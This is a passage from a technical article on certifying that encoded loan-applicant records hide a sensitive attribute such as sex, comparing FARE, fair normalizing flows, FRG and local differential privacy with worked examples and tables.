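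Cherubin notes that no speed of convergence can be proved if the only assumption is that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. One can instead check by experiment whether the estimated minimum error is below the error of real attacks and has nearly stopped falling as data are added. On 9,000 recordings of visits to 100 pages, estimates based on selected features of the traffic passed this check. Estimates based on the complete traffic had not converged, because they were higher than those based on features. This is impossible for the true values, since the features contain no information that the complete traffic lacks. The bank could use the nearest-neighbour formula as one more warning of a leak, but a low result would not guarantee that there is no leak.

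### An encoder with few outputs

To get a certificate, the bank needs more than a sample. Jovanović and colleagues' method, FARE, restricts the encoder to a small number of possible output vectors, which they call cells. Many applicants then share each vector, so the bank can count the men and women in each cell. FARE has four steps.

1. Train a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of questions about their records, and give everyone who ends in the same leaf the same vector. The training chooses questions that separate people by outcome but keep the sexes mixed. It minimises (1 − γ) × 2*p*(1 − *p*) + γ × (½ − 2*q*(1 − *q*)), where *p* is the share of a leaf's people with a positive outcome, *q* is the share who are men, and γ sets the strength of the censoring.
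2. Use the training data to put confidence limits on the share of men among all applicants.
3. Use a second group of people, whom the tree has never seen, to put confidence limits on the shares of men and women in each cell.
4. Use a third group to estimate how common each cell is, and combine the results.

The combination uses the optimal adversary's balanced accuracy, rewritten in terms of quantities that can be counted:

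BA\* = Σ P(cell) × max( P(man | cell) / 2P(man), P(woman | cell) / 2P(woman) ).

Replacing each share with its least favourable limit gives an upper bound on BA\*. Doubling that bound and subtracting 1 gives the certificate. Jovanović and colleagues allow a 0.5% chance of error in the second step, 4% in the third (divided among the cells) and 0.5% in the fourth. These add up to 5%, so the certificate holds with at least 95% confidence. When it holds, it applies to all lenders at once, whatever kind of model they use.

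Suppose we use the three-value encoder with 10,000 people, half of them men, in each of steps 2 to 4, and the counts happen to match the population exactly.

- In step 2, the limits on the share of men are 48.6% and 51.4%. The factors 1/2P(man) and 1/2P(woman), which would be 1 if the shares were known to be equal, can therefore be as large as 1.029.
- In step 3, 2,000 of the 3,000 people with the low value are men, or 66.7%, and the upper limit is 68.8%. The high value gives the same numbers. Among the 4,000 people with the middle value, 75% are women, and the upper limit is 76.7%.
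- Multiplying by 1.029 gives 0.708 for low and high and 0.789 for middle.
- In step 4, 60% of people have a low or high value, so the average is 0.6 × 0.708 + 0.4 × 0.789 = 0.740. The allowance for chance in this average adds 0.001.

The certificate is 2 × 0.7415 − 1 ≈ 0.48, compared with a true maximum gap of 0.40. More people would bring it closer.

| People in each of steps 2 to 4 | Certificate |
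|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 0.48 |
| 100,000 | 0.43 |
| No limit | 0.40 |

The same procedure works for any encoder with a small number of possible outputs, but rounding an ordinary vector does not make that number small enough. Fifty numbers rounded to 0 or 1 can still form about 10¹⁵ different vectors, so nearly every cell could be empty or hold a single applicant.

### How tight is the certificate, and what does it cost?

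Jovanović and colleagues checked one encoder trained on medical records, with patients' age group as the sensitive attribute. An ordinary classifier using its vectors had 79.3% accuracy and a parity gap of 26.2%, and the certified upper bound on the gap was 39.1%. They then trained 24 other classifiers on the same vectors, half for accuracy and half to be as unfair as possible, and all had gaps below 39.1%. Some of those trained for accuracy were less fair than the original classifier, so its gap would have been a poor substitute for the certificate. But the check is weak evidence that the certificate is valid, because 24 classifiers could also stay below a false bound, so the guarantee for all other classifiers depends on the proof.

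Limiting the number of cells discards information. On US census data, the most accurate FARE encoders were up to 1.5 percentage points less accurate than a classifier using the original records. Adding cells recovers some accuracy but raises the certificate. With settings that favoured accuracy, going from 3 cells to 50 raised accuracy from 78.6% to 81.2% and the certificate from 0.14 to 0.30, even though the gap of an ordinary classifier fell from 0.08 to 0.06. The certificate rises partly because each cell has fewer people to count, and partly because a hostile lender has more cells to choose from.

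The certificates were much looser when the vectors had to serve new tasks. The researchers trained encoders on the medical records and used the vectors to predict five other conditions. When they chose the most accurate encoder whose ordinary classifier had a gap of at most 0.20, the certificates ranged from 0.48 to 0.73. Under a certificate of 0.73, a lender could approve 80% of one group and 7% of the other. When they lowered the limit to 0.05, two of the five certificates were still 0.43 and 0.57. On some tasks, other methods were considerably more accurate at the same measured gap, but they had no certificate.

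A certificate also applies only to the population from which the bank drew its sample. Results deteriorated somewhat when the researchers trained on Californian census data from 2015 and tested on 2016 data. If the bank certifies 100 encoders and releases the one with the lowest figure, it has to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among all 100.

### Computing the optimal adversary

Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, keep the vectors continuous and make the optimal adversary computable in another way. A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network for which one can calculate how much it stretches or squeezes space at each point. If the producer knows how likely each record *x* is among men, the flow *f* gives the likelihood of each vector *z*:

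p(*z* | man) = p(f⁻¹(*z*) | man) × |det ∂f⁻¹/∂*z*|.

The last factor accounts for the stretching. The same calculation gives the likelihood for women, and the optimal adversary guesses the group with the higher likelihood. The producer then only has to measure this one adversary's accuracy. With about 22,000 men and 22,000 women, the estimated maximum gap is within 2 points of the true maximum at 95% confidence, if the likelihoods are right.

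An invertible encoder can hide an applicant's sex even though it loses no information. The method trains two encoders, one for each sex, to produce the same distribution of vectors. Each vector could then have come from one man's record or one woman's, and nothing in it shows which. The bank must therefore know an applicant's sex before it can encode the record.

For records with a finite number of values, the best pairing comes from sorting each group's values from rarest to most common and matching them in order. In the three-value example, the men's shares in that order are 20%, 40% and 40%, and the women's are 20%, 20% and 60%. Matching them lowers the maximum gap from 0.4 to 0.2. But women with the middle value now get the same code as men with the low or high value. If applicants with the middle value would default and the others would repay, a lender can no longer tell from this code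 whether an applicant would default. Balunović and colleagues therefore also match values within each predicted outcome, and choose at random between the two pairings to balance fairness against accuracy.

They compared their method with three kinds of adversarial training on the task of predicting income from census records. "Same family" in the table means an adversary of the kind used in training. The outside adversary was either a larger network or one that first applied simple preprocessing to the vectors.

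| Method | Task accuracy | Adversary, same family | Adversary, outside family | Calculated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial forgetting | 86.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | None |
| Maximum-entropy training | 85.9% | 50.0% | 85.2% | None |
| Madras and colleagues' method | 86.1% | 72.1% | 84.6% | None |
| Fair normalizing flows | 84.4% | Not applicable | 59.6% | 61.1% |

The calculated limit assumes that the producer knows how likely each record is. In practice, the producer has to estimate these likelihoods from data, so the 61.1% is a limit for the estimated population. Balunović and colleagues prove that if each group's estimate is within a given total variation distance of the truth, the maximum gap rises by at most twice that distance. With an error of 0.05 in each group, the limit of 61.1% would become 66.1%. But bounding that error from a sample has the same problem as bounding the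 leak, unless the producer assumes that the likelihoods are smooth or have a known form.

The researchers argue that their estimates are good enough because trained adversaries stayed within the calculated limits. That is reassuring, but those adversaries may have missed the same patterns as the density estimates. The researchers also suggest that a regulator could oversee how producers estimate the densities. This would make someone accountable for the assumption but would not prove it.

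### A trained adversary inside the guarantee

The method in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, called FRG, lets the producer choose the largest acceptable parity gap and the confidence level in advance. It holds out part of the data, trains an encoder on the rest, and trains a fresh adversary on that encoder's vectors. It then uses the held-out data to calculate an upper confidence limit for the adversary's parity gap. If this limit is below the chosen maximum, FRG releases the encoder. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found" and does not test a second encoder on the same held-out data.

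This is the ordinary leakage test with a sensible stopping rule and a proper allowance for chance. The theorem states that the probability of FRG releasing an encoder that breaks the promise is at most δ, such as 10%. It assumes an optimal adversary, which the researchers list as a limitation because in practice they use a trained neural network.

The guarantee fails without that assumption. Suppose the bank tests the three-value encoder against a maximum gap of 0.25, using the one-threshold adversary, whose gap is 0.2. With 5,000 men and 5,000 women, the upper limit on that adversary's gap at 90% confidence is about 0.215, so the encoder passes, although a lender can produce a gap of 0.4. Testing a million people would lower the upper limit to about 0.2015 and make the false result look more certain. The test can guarantee only that this adversary's gap on new people from the same population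 will probably be below the upper limit.

The experiments can't show whether the adversary was close enough to optimal. On three datasets, FRG's encoders exceeded the chosen gap in at most 10% of runs, even when the researchers trained downstream models to predict the sensitive attribute. But those models were neural networks, like the adversary inside the test, and could have missed the same information. Each setting also had only 20 runs, and even 20 successes out of 20 would be compatible with a true failure rate of almost 14%.

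The paper reports that FARE's certificates were often several times larger than the gap FRG was set to guarantee. The comparison favours FRG because FARE's certificates include the uncertainty about the best adversary, while FRG's guarantee assumes there is none.

The researchers also tried a version that needs no adversary and instead limits the mutual information between the vector and the attribute. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.2 on census data, it allowed only 0.0044 nats of information. Actual gaps stayed near zero, but the vectors were poor at predicting income, and the researchers concluded that the method is impractical. The formula by Gupta and colleagues makes the limit stricter than it needs to be. Correcting the formula would allow four times as much information, about 0.018 nats, but the method would still be conservative because it limits everything the vector reveals about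 the record in order to limit what it reveals about the attribute.

### Guarantees from noise

A producer can avoid estimating anything about the population by adding random noise of a known kind to each vector. The standard guarantee of this type is local differential privacy. It requires that for any two records *x* and *x′*, and any set of possible outputs,

P(output in the set | *x*) ≤ e^ε × P(output in the set | *x′*).

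A small ε means that every record could have produced any given output with nearly the same probability. Since this holds for every pair of records, it also holds for the averages over all men and all women. For any set of vectors, the share of one group in the set is then at most e^ε times the share of the other. It follows that

BA\* ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

| ε | Largest ratio of approval rates | Limit on balanced accuracy | Limit on parity gap |
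|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 5 points |
| 0.223 | 1.25 | 55.6% | 11 points |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% | 46 points |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88.1% | 76 points |

These limits hold for every adversary and every population, with no sampling error. They also bound the ratio between the groups' approval rates, which balanced accuracy alone cannot do. At an ε of 0.223, a lender who works only from the vectors cannot break the 80% rule.

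The local version differs from ordinary differential privacy, which limits how much one person's presence in the training data can affect the finished model. Balunović and colleagues point out that a model with that protection can still let someone infer sensitive attributes from correlations in the population. An encoder trained with ordinary differential privacy might therefore reveal every applicant's sex.

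The local version hides everything in the record equally well, including information the bank needs. Repayers and defaulters are also two groups, so the 55.6% limit applies to predicting repayment too. Suppose the bank protects the three-value encoder by reporting the true value 38.5% of the time and each of the other two 30.8% of the time, which gives an ε of 0.223. The maximum parity gap falls from 0.4 to 0.03. But if the bank could originally predict repayment perfectly from the value, its best balanced accuracy falls from 100% to 53.8%.

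Longer vectors need far more noise. If each of the bank's fifty numbers lies between 0 and 1, two records can differ by up to 50 in total. The usual method adds noise with an average size of 50/ε to each number. At an ε of 0.223, that average is 224, which would leave almost nothing of the original numbers.

Producers can use less noise, but then they need to calculate what an adversary could still do. Cherubin and colleagues simulated a system with 100 secrets spread over 10,000 possible outputs, where the optimal adversary's error is known exactly. When the noise moved the output by about 10 steps on average, that adversary was wrong only 0.7% of the time. Noise ten times as large raised its error to 60%, still well below the 99% error of guessing.

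That calculation was possible because the researchers had designed the whole system. For a real encoder, the leak also depends on how the vectors are distributed before noise is added. Jovanović and colleagues discuss an earlier method that adds bell-shaped noise to representations. Its bound holds only on average over possible datasets, and it depends on a property of the encoder that is computationally infeasible to determine exactly.

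As with FairNVT, the protection weakens if the bank draws fresh noise each time it releases the same applicant's vector. The values of ε add up, so five releases at ε = 0.223 total about 1.12 and raise the limit on an adversary's balanced accuracy from 55.6% to 75.3%.
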